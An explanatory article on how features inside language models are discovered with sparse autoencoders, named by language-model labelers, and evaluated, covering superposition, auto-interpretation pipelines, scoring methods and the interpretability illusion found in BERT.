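# Labels for Learned Features: How Naming What a Model Has Learned Can Be Mistaken for Understanding It

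## How features are found inside a model and given names

A feature label is a word or short phrase, such as "mentions of coffee and related terms", that researchers attach to a unit inside a neural network to say what the unit represents. Labels are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by examining its internal computations as well as its outputs. A single model can yield millions of units, too many for people to examine one by one, so language models write most of the labels. Judging a label requires knowing where the units come from and what information the labeling model was given.

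### Neurons, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. At certain points a layer applies a simple function to each number in the list separately, and researchers call a single position in such a list a neuron. GPT-2 XL, a model OpenAI released in 2019, has 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 layers, or 307,200 in all. Researchers usually say a neuron fires on an input when its activation there is above zero, and *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) uses the same convention.

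The obvious way to read a network is to find out what makes each neuron fire. This works for some neurons, such as those in some image models that respond cleanly to curves. Many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, a mixture that no short label covers.

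A layer's activations at one token form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A direction in that space is a combination of neurons in fixed proportions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, argue that networks tend to represent properties of the input as directions. A single neuron is the special case of a direction that runs along one axis. The best-known evidence comes from the vectors that older language systems assigned to words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Researchers therefore use "feature" for any neuron or direction that they treat as one unit of meaning. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as properties that humans understand, but decided against it because a network might pick up a real pattern, in protein chemistry for example, that nobody yet understands.

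If features are directions, a layer can hold more of them than it has neurons, which is called superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Because the angles are not exact, features interfere, so when one is active, others look faintly active too. This interference stays small if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two of them are then seldom active together. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

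In such a network, a neuron responds to several features because its axis partly aligns with several feature directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the architecture fixes the axes while training determines the feature directions, and the two need not line up.

Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues still found them in models trained to have activity so sparse that superposition could not occur. They explain this with the example of a model that has one neuron and sees four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Because the mixed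 neuron gives the lower loss, training for prediction will tend to produce it.

### Sparse autoencoders

If the useful units are sparse directions, the next step is to recover them from the activations. The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, took hold as the tool for this in 2023, with *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues. An SAE is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on activations recorded from the model they want to study. It rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

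It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a longer list f, with one number for every feature in the dictionary:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

Here E is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so that most features come out exactly zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector by adding up feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation:

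x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small, on average, over the recorded activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second encourages sparsity by adding a penalty that grows with feature activity, so a description that uses few features is penalized less than one that uses many. The constant λ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder gives up for sparsity. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on eight billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. They concentrated on one with 4,096 features.

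Neither term in the autoencoder's training objective measures whether a person can understand a feature. Researchers hope that the directions which give a sparse description are also the meaningful ones. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to judge whether an autoencoder had worked, but found none that satisfied them. They instead inspected features by hand and used indirect signs, such as how often features fire.

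The approach worked fairly well. One author scored neurons and SAE features for interpretability, without knowing which were which, on a rubric with a maximum of 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the author could not even form a hypothesis about it. The median for features, which were scored separately at different levels of activity, was 12. But of the 4,096 features, 168 never fired in 100 million examples, and another 292 fired less than once in a million and behaved oddly in other ways.

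The result is a numbered list of features without names. Feature 3450 in that dictionary fires on Arabic script, but the autoencoder doesn't label it as such. A person or a model has to look at where the feature fires and name it.

### Auto-interpretation

People traditionally name a unit by reading its top-activating examples, the inputs on which it fires most strongly. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 do this reading for every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Most later work on this automated method, called auto-interpretation, is based on their procedure, which Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) describe step by step in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*.

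The team first ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2's training data through the model and recorded each neuron's activation on each token. For every neuron, they kept the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token. GPT-4 received these five excerpts, with the neuron's activation marked beside each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron seemed to respond to. GPT-4 then used only this description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of excerpts that had not been used to write it. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

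Most descriptions scored poorly. According to OpenAI's own summary, published under the same title, a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons received a description that scored 0.8 or higher, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. Polysemantic neurons are part of the reason, and the labeler is another. Lee and colleagues tried simpler prompts, including one that showed each excerpt as ordinary text followed by a list of the tokens that activated the neuron most. Five of the authors then rated the descriptions without knowing which method had produced each one. When the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, this change alone raised the average rating from about 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5. With GPT-4, the difference almost disappeared.

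The procedure can be applied to any unit that has a numerical value for each token, so it can label SAE features as well as neurons. Within months, Cunningham's group and Bricken's group were both using it to label SAE features. Bricken and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude as the labeler. Their one substantive change was to draw examples from the whole range of a feature's activity, because a polysemantic unit can appear to represent a single concept when only its strongest activations are examined.

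*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) extended labelling to millions of features with an open pipeline. The pipeline runs ten million tokens of web text through the model. For each feature, it picks 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which the feature fires, marks the tokens responsible and prompts Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to write a label. In the simplest version of scoring, a model identifies which of several texts should make the feature fire, which is far cheaper than the earlier method of predicting an activation for every token. Generating the labels costs about $200 per million features.

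Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern stretching over more than 32 tokens is hard to see in a 32-token excerpt. In the larger of two dictionaries they tested for Google's Gemma 2 9B, about 15% of the features in a layer never fired on the sample, so the labeler had no examples of them to work from.

One feature from their work shows how a name is produced from examples. The excerpts that made it fire included "will return to about its", "a return of responsibility", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". A person might have labeled the feature "going back". The labeling model wrote "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", and added that these often signal a return or a reversal. A scoring model then used the label to sort new snippets, among them "We needed to go back" and "baritone Christopher Dylan", into those that should activate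 the feature and those that should not. The label is usable but broader than the evidence behind it, because the four quoted excerpts that made the feature fire are all about going back, while the label's opening words cover movement of any kind.

### Where the labels appear and who uses them

Many readers meet such labels on Neuronpedia, an open-source site created by Johnny Lin. Its search covers more than 50 million features and other vectors from models by Google, Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI and others. A feature's page typically shows its labels, its top-activating examples, how often it fires, and which next tokens it makes more or less likely. For one feature in the small version of GPT-2, GPT-3.5 generated the label "names of characters from superhero movies and comics", and GPT-4o-mini generated a longer one about Marvel and DC. The tokens this feature promotes most include "Batman" and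 "Deadpool", but also "sequels", "Dracula" and "trilogy", which a reader would not expect from either label.

For a long time the site relied mainly on an adapted version of the Bills procedure. In June 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) introduced a different method, because the old one used only the tokens where a feature peaks and so missed features that predict what follows. One feature in Gemma 2 2B was labeled "citation numbers", but in every sampled text the token right after the peak was "8". The new method shows the labeler those following tokens, along with the tokens the feature promotes, and it produced the label "say 8". Another feature's label changed from a jumble of locations, political words and code to "cities". The labels are deliberately short, partly to fit into crowded diagrams, and Lin concedes that the method may miss subtle patterns across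 longer stretches of text.

Different labelers can give the same feature different names. On Neuronpedia's page for the older method, *oai_token-act-pair*, GPT-4o labeled one Gemma feature "names of places or locations", while GPT-4o-mini labeled it as economic agreements or negotiations. The page for the 2025 method, *np_max-act-logits*, has a feature that one model named "con" and another "science/tech"; the sample text contains the word "non-consecutively". On the page for *np_acts-logits-general*, a later method that the site has used on Gemma 3, one published label consists of hundreds of words of the labeling model's own working notes, which break off before reaching an answer. These cases show that a label can go online without anyone having read it. They are little evidence of how common errors are, and many of the entries around them ("browser developer tools", "bleed") look sensible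 against the one snippet shown.

People who use features mostly choose them by label. In steering, a researcher raises or lowers a feature's activity while the model runs to change the output. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researcher finds the feature with the right label, changes its number in the encoder's list, lets the decoder rebuild the activation vector, and puts the result back into the model. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, did this in Llama 3.1 with the feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms". Given the opening "My favorite drink is", the unaltered model wrote about margaritas and mojitos, while the model with the feature turned up wrote about coffee.

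Readers also rely heavily on labels to interpret circuit diagrams, which trace how features in earlier layers contribute to features in later layers and finally to the output. Neuronpedia users had generated almost 5,000 of these diagrams by June 2025. Readers hover over each node to see its label, then piece together an account of the model's reasoning from a chain of labels.

The stakes are highest in safety work. Bricken and colleagues listed monitoring a network for particular features as one use of a good dictionary, and OpenAI hoped to interpret its largest models to catch safety problems before and after release. An auditor might start by searching Neuronpedia for "deception". The search by meaning compares the query with the text of the labels, so it is unlikely to find a relevant feature with a poor label. The site's other search runs a passage through the model and lists the features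 that respond most strongly to it. This search doesn't depend on the labels, but the auditor will probably still use them to decide which features to open.

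## What a label claims and how the claim is tested

An auditor who opens a feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" will probably assume that the feature fires whenever a text mentions coffee, that it fires on nothing else, that it has a coffee-related effect on what the model writes, and that no other feature in the dictionary fits the label equally well. A label can be right on one of these points and wrong on the rest, so each needs its own test. Since most labelers see little or nothing of a feature's effects, a new label is mainly a guess about which inputs make the feature fire.

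### Misses and firing outside the label

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, turned the two assumptions about inputs into a definition. They treat the meaning of a label E as the set of strings it covers, written ⟦E⟧. For the label "years between 2000 and 2003", the set contains "2000" and "2001", but also "the year before 2002". If a(q) is the activation of neuron a on the string q, then E explains a on a collection of test inputs when, for every q in the collection:

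a(q) > 0 exactly when q ∈ ⟦E⟧

A neuron violates the label "between 2000 and 2003" if it is inactive on "2001", which is a miss, or active on "pizza", which is firing outside the label. There is always another way to describe a year, so the full set of strings is infinite, and any real test relies on a finite sample that someone has to choose. Even for this simple label, Huang and colleagues had to stipulate that the range includes 2000 and 2003.

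Few labels meet the definition perfectly, so they also measured how close a label comes. They used the label as a predictor of when the neuron fires:

precision = covered texts on which the neuron fires ÷ all covered texts

recall = covered texts on which the neuron fires ÷ all texts on which the neuron fires

A label can be scored by how well it predicts when the feature fires. Inputs that fit the label but don't activate the feature lower precision, and activations on inputs that don't fit the label lower recall. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low.

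Precision and recall swap if the feature is treated as the detector and the label as the truth. Suppose a feature labeled "coffee" fires on half of all coffee texts and on nothing else. The label predicts the feature with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, while the feature detects coffee texts with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Both conventions appear in the literature, so readers have to check which one each paper uses before comparing figures.

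EleutherAI, the research group behind the open labeling pipeline, also uses the label to predict when a feature fires. It illustrates the trade-off between precision and recall with a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" has high recall because it covers every case where the feature fires, but low precision because it also covers "bus stop". The label "stop after don't" has high precision but low recall, because it leaves out "won't stop".

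### The 2023 audit of GPT-2 XL

OpenAI's original score, the correlation between predicted and real activations, came from only ten texts per neuron, five on which the neuron fired most strongly and five drawn at random. Huang and colleagues showed how a wrong label can get full marks on such a sample. Take a neuron that fires only on "2000" and label it "year 2000 and 2001". The five strongest texts all contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly. It can only go wrong if one of the five random texts happens to contain "2001". If a fraction p of all texts do, the chance of that is

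1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one text in a thousand contains "2001", about 0.5% of draws include such a text, and the label can score perfectly on the other 99.5%. If the test instead uses only texts the label covers, half with "2000" and half with "2001", the neuron fires on half of them, so the label's precision is 0.50.

They then ran this kind of test on OpenAI's labels. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons in GPT-2 XL (about the top 0.6%) whose labels had scored at least 0.8. To check whether each neuron fired on what its label covered, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases covered by the label and write a sentence containing each one. To check whether the neuron also fired on anything else, they searched a large body of text for tokens on which it fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them. They reviewed the test sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed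 the wrong and ambiguous ones.

OpenAI's highest-scoring labels had a mean precision of 0.64, a mean recall of 0.50 and a mean F1 of 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the real labels did carry information. But on average, the neurons did not fire on about a third of the texts their labels covered, and half of their firing was on texts the labels did not cover.

The F1 scores also had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's scores. Every neuron in the sample had already scored between 0.8 and 1 on OpenAI's measure, and a correlation is harder to detect in such a narrow range, so this is weaker evidence that the two measures disagree in general. Still, the original score did not help in choosing among the top-rated labels.

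A neuron labeled "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and it failed to fire on some days that did not follow "on". Another neuron, labeled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", responded about as strongly to "major" and "significant" as to "minor" and "insignificant". Among 100 labels whose neurons also fired on text the label didn't cover, the team found at least six where the extra firing was on antonyms. More often it was on something coherent but unrelated to the label, as one would expect from polysemantic neurons.

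The wording of the labels also made them hard to test. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to". It is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers mozzarella, or all Italian food, and nobody can count the misses until someone decides what the label covers.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons play the role their labels suggest. In their example, the researcher runs the model on "The year after 2000 is" and records the neuron's activation, then runs the model on "The year after 2023 is" with the recorded value swapped in. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron does not carry the year in a way that matters for this task.

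The experiments used groups of neurons whose labels named the same common concept, such as numbers, verbs or locations, with two tasks for each concept. Neurons chosen by label score changed the model's answers about as often as neurons chosen at random. Numbers were the one exception, and even there the labels did much worse than a baseline that chose neurons by measuring how strongly they responded to the concept. No single neuron changed the model's behavior on any task, but that may not reflect a problem with the labels, since changing one neuron won't alter a concept spread over hundreds. The gap between the labels and the baseline is harder to explain without faulting the labels, because the baseline used the same number of neurons from the same layers and had much larger effects.

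All of this concerns single neurons in a 2019 model and the first generation of automatic labels. Paulo and colleagues later found that SAE features were easier to label than neurons, scoring significantly better on the same tests.

### Detection and fuzzing

The cheap test that Paulo and colleagues use, in which a judge model picks out the texts that should make a feature fire, is called detection. In their main comparisons, each feature had 100 texts on which it fired, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 on which it did not. The detection score is the average of two shares:

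½ × (share of firing texts the judge accepts + share of silent texts the judge rejects)

A judge that guesses scores about 0.5. On Gemma 2 9B, the median score was 0.74, against 0.51 for labels assigned to features at random. A quarter of the labels scored 0.63 or less, which is not far above guessing. A low score can also result from a weaker judge, since smaller judge models gave lower scores.

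Fuzzing tests a label on individual tokens instead of whole texts. The judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. In some texts the marks are on tokens where the feature fired, and in others they are elsewhere. The median fuzzing score was 0.76.

The two scores can differ sharply. One Gemma feature, labeled as verbs that link a subject to additional information, fires on the "is" in sentences like "This is needed because Magento". Its fuzzing score was 0.9 and its detection score was 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. The judge could recognize "is" as a linking verb when the fuzzing test marked it. Detection required the judge to pick out the right sentences without marks, and the label is too vague about context for that because many sentences contain a linking verb.

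Human ratings give some support to both scores. People rated how well 81 labels fit the texts on which their features fired, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the fuzzing score, 0.59 with the detection score, and 0.60 with OpenAI's older simulation score.

Both tests are weakest at catching labels that are too broad. Most features fire in less than 0.1% of the data, so a random text where the feature doesn't fire seldom has anything to do with the label. The label "the word stop" would do well on such a test even if the feature also needs "don't" or "won't" to fire, because few of the random texts contain "stop". EleutherAI acknowledged this "2001" problem in 2024 and tried a more direct check, in which a model reads the label and writes ten texts that should make the feature fire. For a significant fraction of 300 labels on GPT-2 features, the texts didn't make the feature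 fire. The labels may have left out necessary context, or the model may have written poor examples.

Test items can also be built in a way that makes high scores possible without the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The site cuts each firing text to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the ninth token is nearly always marked in the correctly marked texts, while it is almost never marked in the wrongly marked ones. Answering "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked, without using the label, scored 0.979. The language models that judged the same items with the label averaged 0.838.

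Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the site's code, and part of the result depends on that reconstruction. If the marks in the wrongly marked texts fell at random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the judges would no longer be statistically significant. But a second rule, which only counts the marks regardless of their position, scored 0.969.

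It is unclear whether the judges exploit these shortcuts. On the 16 items per judge where the ninth-token rule gives the wrong answer, the judges mostly gave the right one. Chen also had one commercial model predict activations from labels for 49 features, first on the centered snippets and then on ordinary passages cut at random points. The average correlation fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the passages were also longer, which may have contributed to the drop. Shuffled labels scored only 0.013 on the ordinary passages, so the model was using the labels. The features ranked similarly in both tests, so comparisons between them may well hold up. But the level of a fuzzing score means little without the score of the best rule that ignores the label.

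Labels are not always tested only on held-out inputs. Chen found that in the current version of EleutherAI's code, 10 of the 50 firing texts used to test each label had also been shown to the labeler.

### Separate scores for separate failures

A single score also doesn't show what is wrong with a label. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) proposes four scores instead.

Clarity measures whether the label is precise enough for a language model to write texts from it that make the feature fire. The test compares the feature's activations on these texts with its activations on random natural texts. Clarity is |2P − 1|, where P is the share of pairs, with one text from each group, in which the written text has the higher activation. It is 0 when the feature does not distinguish the two groups and 1 when it separates them completely.

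Responsiveness uses the same formula on natural texts only. A model rates how clearly each text expresses the label's concept. The researchers drop the doubtful cases and compare activations on the texts that express the concept with activations on those that don't.

Purity measures, on the same rated texts, how much of the feature's strong firing belongs to the concept. The researchers rank the texts by activation and compute the share of texts above each possible cutoff that express the concept. Purity is an average of these shares, so a polysemantic feature will score low. Because the feature is the detector here, this "precision" corresponds to what Huang and colleagues call recall.

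Faithfulness measures how much steering the feature makes the model's output express the concept. The researchers steer the feature at several strengths and have a model judge how many of the continuations express the concept. If R₀ is the share with the feature switched off and R is the highest share at any strength, faithfulness is (R − R₀)/(1 − R₀), or zero if steering never raises the share.

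Puri and colleagues applied these scores to 1,000 randomly chosen SAE features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, for dictionaries of two sizes. They compared the labels on Neuronpedia with labels they had generated from prompts improved using their own scores.

| Labels and dictionary size | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, 16,000 features | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
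| Improved prompts, 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Neuronpedia, 65,000 features | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Improved prompts, 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

Better prompts raised the first three scores in both dictionaries, so some of the problems with the published labels came from how the labeler was prompted. Faithfulness barely improved and is low throughout. The faithfulness score also misses features that suppress a concept, and it does not measure whether the steered text still makes sense.

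The gap between clarity and responsiveness often comes from labels that are nearly right. One feature labeled "belt" responds to the phrase "under someone's belt", as in "two wins under their belt". Its responsiveness and purity were high, but its clarity was low because a model asked to write about belts will mostly write about clothing. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which Neuronpedia labeled a feature as web development instructions, but texts written from that label did not activate it at all. The feature turned out to respond to material about Dart, a programming language, and texts written from the corrected label activated it strongly. This case was chosen to demonstrate a new labeling method, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

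Larger dictionaries scored worse, which Puri and colleagues attribute to features that divide concepts more finely and so are harder to describe. Paulo and colleagues had found the opposite using detection and fuzzing. The two groups used different models and labelers, but their different tests could explain much of the disagreement. An overly broad label loses little when tested on random texts where the feature is silent, and finer features are easier to label too broadly.

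Training a labeler to do well on one score may also not improve its other scores. Puri and colleagues examined labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, written by a model trained on descriptions with high simulation scores. Many had low purity despite their high simulation scores. Labels for the tenth of neurons with the best simulation scores were only marginally better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity.

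### Counterexamples that resemble the real thing

The obvious remedy for broad labels is to test them on texts that don't make the feature fire but closely resemble texts that do. For the "stop" feature, these would be sentences that contain "stop" but not "don't" or "won't". Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, choose their non-firing examples by similarity for this reason. They argue that existing labels tend to be too broad and to ignore polysemanticity, and they report that using more similar examples exposes biases in earlier labeling methods.

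They also replaced single-phrase labels with structured ones made up of components, and used a tree-based procedure to refine each label over several rounds. Both changes improved the labels in their experiments. A structured label is also easier to correct, because a counterexample can count against one component but not the others. The format partly follows a 2023 recommendation by Huang and colleagues, who doubted that ordinary language was precise enough for technical decisions and suggested a formal notation, such as a programming language.

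Close counterexamples can also come from the dictionary itself. Two features whose decoder directions nearly coincide often respond to related texts, so a text that activates only one of them is a hard test for the other's label. EleutherAI tried this in 2024 but had not fully dealt with features that activate together, and a text that activates both is not a counterexample. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this problem by using up to 50 texts per feature that activate a similar feature but not the one being tested. It also uses 50 random texts that don't activate the tested feature. Two language models write the labels, and each judges only those written by the other. Of the tests described here, this one comes closest to testing the auditor's last assumption, that the label picks out this feature and not its neighbor, although it can only rule out the neighbors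 included in the test.

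## Why the strongest examples can suggest the wrong concept

A labeler can only name what its examples have in common, and most labelers work from the examples that activate a feature most strongly. Feldhus and Kopf found in late 2025 that most methods still follow OpenAI's 2023 procedure and give each unit one description. If a neuron fires somewhere in 30,000 of OpenAI's 60,000 excerpts, GPT-4 was given five of those 30,000, or one in 6,000.

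A neuron's top five examples can misrepresent what it usually responds to. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to song titles, which are rare, and half as strongly to dates, which are common. It fires almost entirely on dates, but its top five examples may all be song titles. In a collection of texts without song titles, the top five would be dates instead. Someone could easily label the neuron from either set, but the label would leave out the other concept it responds to.

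### Neuron 221

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google, 2021) describes a case where the strongest examples suggested the wrong concept. The researchers studied BERT, a 2018 language model that can turn a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. They treated each position in the final layer's vector as a neuron and looked up the sentences with the highest values there.

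The top examples for neuron 221 differed depending on where the sentences came from. On the question site Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, which makes "song titles" the obvious label. In Wikipedia, they described dated events, including an air battle on 15 September 1940 and a 2006 announcement about a football stadium. In novels, they described a character taking something out of a bag or pocket, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

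The full experiment used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset built on Wikipedia, 203,736 from Wikipedia itself, and 198,085 from online novels. Annotators looked at ten sentences at a time and noted any property that at least three of them shared. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, or ten sentences picked at random. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from but not how the team had chosen it.

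Two people judged each set. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 neuron sets (80%), but in 4 of the 29 sets of random sentences (14%). The patterns in the top examples were therefore mostly real, but they didn't carry over from one corpus to another. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. Random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did (82%). The samples are small, with five to eight neuron sets per corpus, but the gap between 80% and 14% is too large to be explained by chance.

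### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

We can picture each sentence as a point on a map, with similar sentences close together, and a neuron as a direction, say north. The neuron's activation is how far north a sentence lies, and its top-activating examples are the northernmost points.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes, one of which is that each corpus covers only part of the space of sentence vectors. A simple classifier could tell the four corpora apart with high accuracy from the vectors alone. The Quora question and the line from a novel that lie farthest along a given direction can therefore be far apart in other directions, and have nothing in common except their position along that one.

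A second cause is needed to explain why there is a pattern at all, and not just why it changes. Sentences on the same subject cluster together, so the ten sentences furthest along a direction often come from one cluster. They then share a subject even if the direction has nothing to do with it. To test this, the team compared the distances between a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbors. The overlap between the two sets of distances, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not. The difference is statistically clear, but both figures are close to zero, so this is weak support for the team's conclusion that the patterns come mainly from clustering.

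A few odd sentences also recur among the top examples. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences farthest from the rest filled 48% of top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 neurons. Removing these outliers did not eliminate the illusion.

The third cause is the people reading the examples. One annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another reported 40 patterns in 25.

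Concepts can be arranged in a model's activation space in three ways. A global concept becomes more common along one direction, whatever the starting point. A dataset-level concept does so only within the region that one corpus covers. The sentences that express a local concept cluster together, but they don't become steadily more common in any direction. Labeling a direction "song titles" implies a global concept, but the top examples from a single corpus look much the same for all three kinds.

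BERT does have some global directions. For each neuron, the team divided the sentences of each corpus into five equal groups by activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. Five groups can be ordered in 5! = 120 ways, and only two of those orders rise or fall steadily, so chance alone would give a steady trend for 2/120, or 1.7%, of neuron–token pairs. The actual figure within a single corpus was between 23% and 30%. Steady trends held across all four corpora for 1.9% of pairs, while chance would give (1/60)⁴, less than one in ten million. For every trend that held across all four, about fourteen appeared in a typical single corpus. The tokens with steady trends for the most neurons were ordinary words such as "can" and "is", which a reader would be unlikely to pick out from ten top sentences.

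Top examples can also hide a global concept when a direction combines several. If it combines ten, its ten strongest sentences may each illustrate a different one, and a reader will see no pattern.

### Whether sparse autoencoders cured the problem

One objection is that this problem concerns neurons, which are often polysemantic, and random directions, which have no reason to mean anything. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to find directions with one meaning each. If a feature has only one meaning, its strongest examples should be its clearest ones.

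In blind ratings, Bricken and colleagues found features much more interpretable than neurons, using examples from 11 evenly spaced levels of activation, not just the strongest. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from Anthropic. They had another model rate how well a label fit the text that made a feature fire, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. Randomly chosen features were more interpretable and more specific than neurons.

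Some of the features Templeton and colleagues found also passed a harder test. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge fires on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. A dataset-level concept would be unlikely to carry over to images. But they chose this feature and three others because their meanings were straightforward, so we don't know how many features would do as well.

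The choice of corpus still matters for SAE features. In the larger Gemma dictionary, 15% of features never fired on the web text that Paulo and colleagues used, compared with about 1% on the Pile, which is closer to the autoencoder's training data. The median detection score was nearly the same for both corpora (0.74 and 0.76), which is reassuring about average quality but doesn't show whether a given feature would get the same label from both.

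Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, looked for leftover polysemanticity in hundreds of autoencoders. They argue that an average over all features is misleading because a few features do much of the work. For each input, they measured a feature's dominance, its share of all the feature activity:

dominance of feature i = fᵢ ÷ (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten features that fired most often accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activity. The most dominant features were systematically less interpretable than the rest, and more often had near-duplicates in the same dictionary. So some autoencoders that looked monosemantic on the usual tests were still polysemantic in practice. The features that matter most in an analysis may be less interpretable than the average suggests.

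### Middle and low activations

A label that fits a feature's strongest examples usually fits its weaker ones less well. Bricken and colleagues measured this for their Arabic script feature, which was easy to check because computers can readily identify Arabic characters. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share is only 25% when the feature is barely active, and rises to 98% at activations above 5.

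When the feature is barely active on a token, the text is Arabic only 25% of the time. That is still nearly 200 times the background rate, so weak activation is evidence of Arabic, but someone who concluded from it alone that the text was Arabic would usually be wrong.

Bricken and colleagues suggest that a learned direction may lie at a slight angle to the ideal one, which would make its weak activations inconsistent. They accept that there may also be some polysemanticity in these weak activations. This concerns them less because strong activations have larger effects on the output, so interpreting those matters most. In their one-layer model this follows almost directly from the arithmetic, but they say there is no conclusive argument for it in deeper models.

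The defense also fails when we record only whether a feature fired. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which proposes using SAE features for statistical tests on collections of text, does this by default, on the grounds that the size of an activation is not yet well understood. That caution is reasonable, but recording features this way gives weak activations the same weight as strong ones, and labels are least reliable for weak activations.

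One possible fix is to show the labeler weak and middling examples as well. Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from top examples with labels written from examples spread evenly over the activation range. Using the wider range raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.77 and the median detection score from 0.72 to 0.74. On a third test, which measures the similarity between the label and each text, labels from top examples scored slightly higher, at 0.70 against 0.68.

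These modest averages hide a trade-off, because labels from top examples were narrower and better at ruling out texts where the feature was inactive, but missed more of its weaker activations. All labels became less accurate at lower activations, and those from top examples declined fastest.

Showing the labeler examples from a feature's whole range, rather than only the top ones, can improve a label or make it worse. From the top examples of one Gemma feature, the labeler wrote a label about buffers, things that separate or protect. With examples from the whole range, it added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the top examples produced a label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89. The wider sample produced one about prepositions, articles and words of possession, which scored 0.54, close to guessing.

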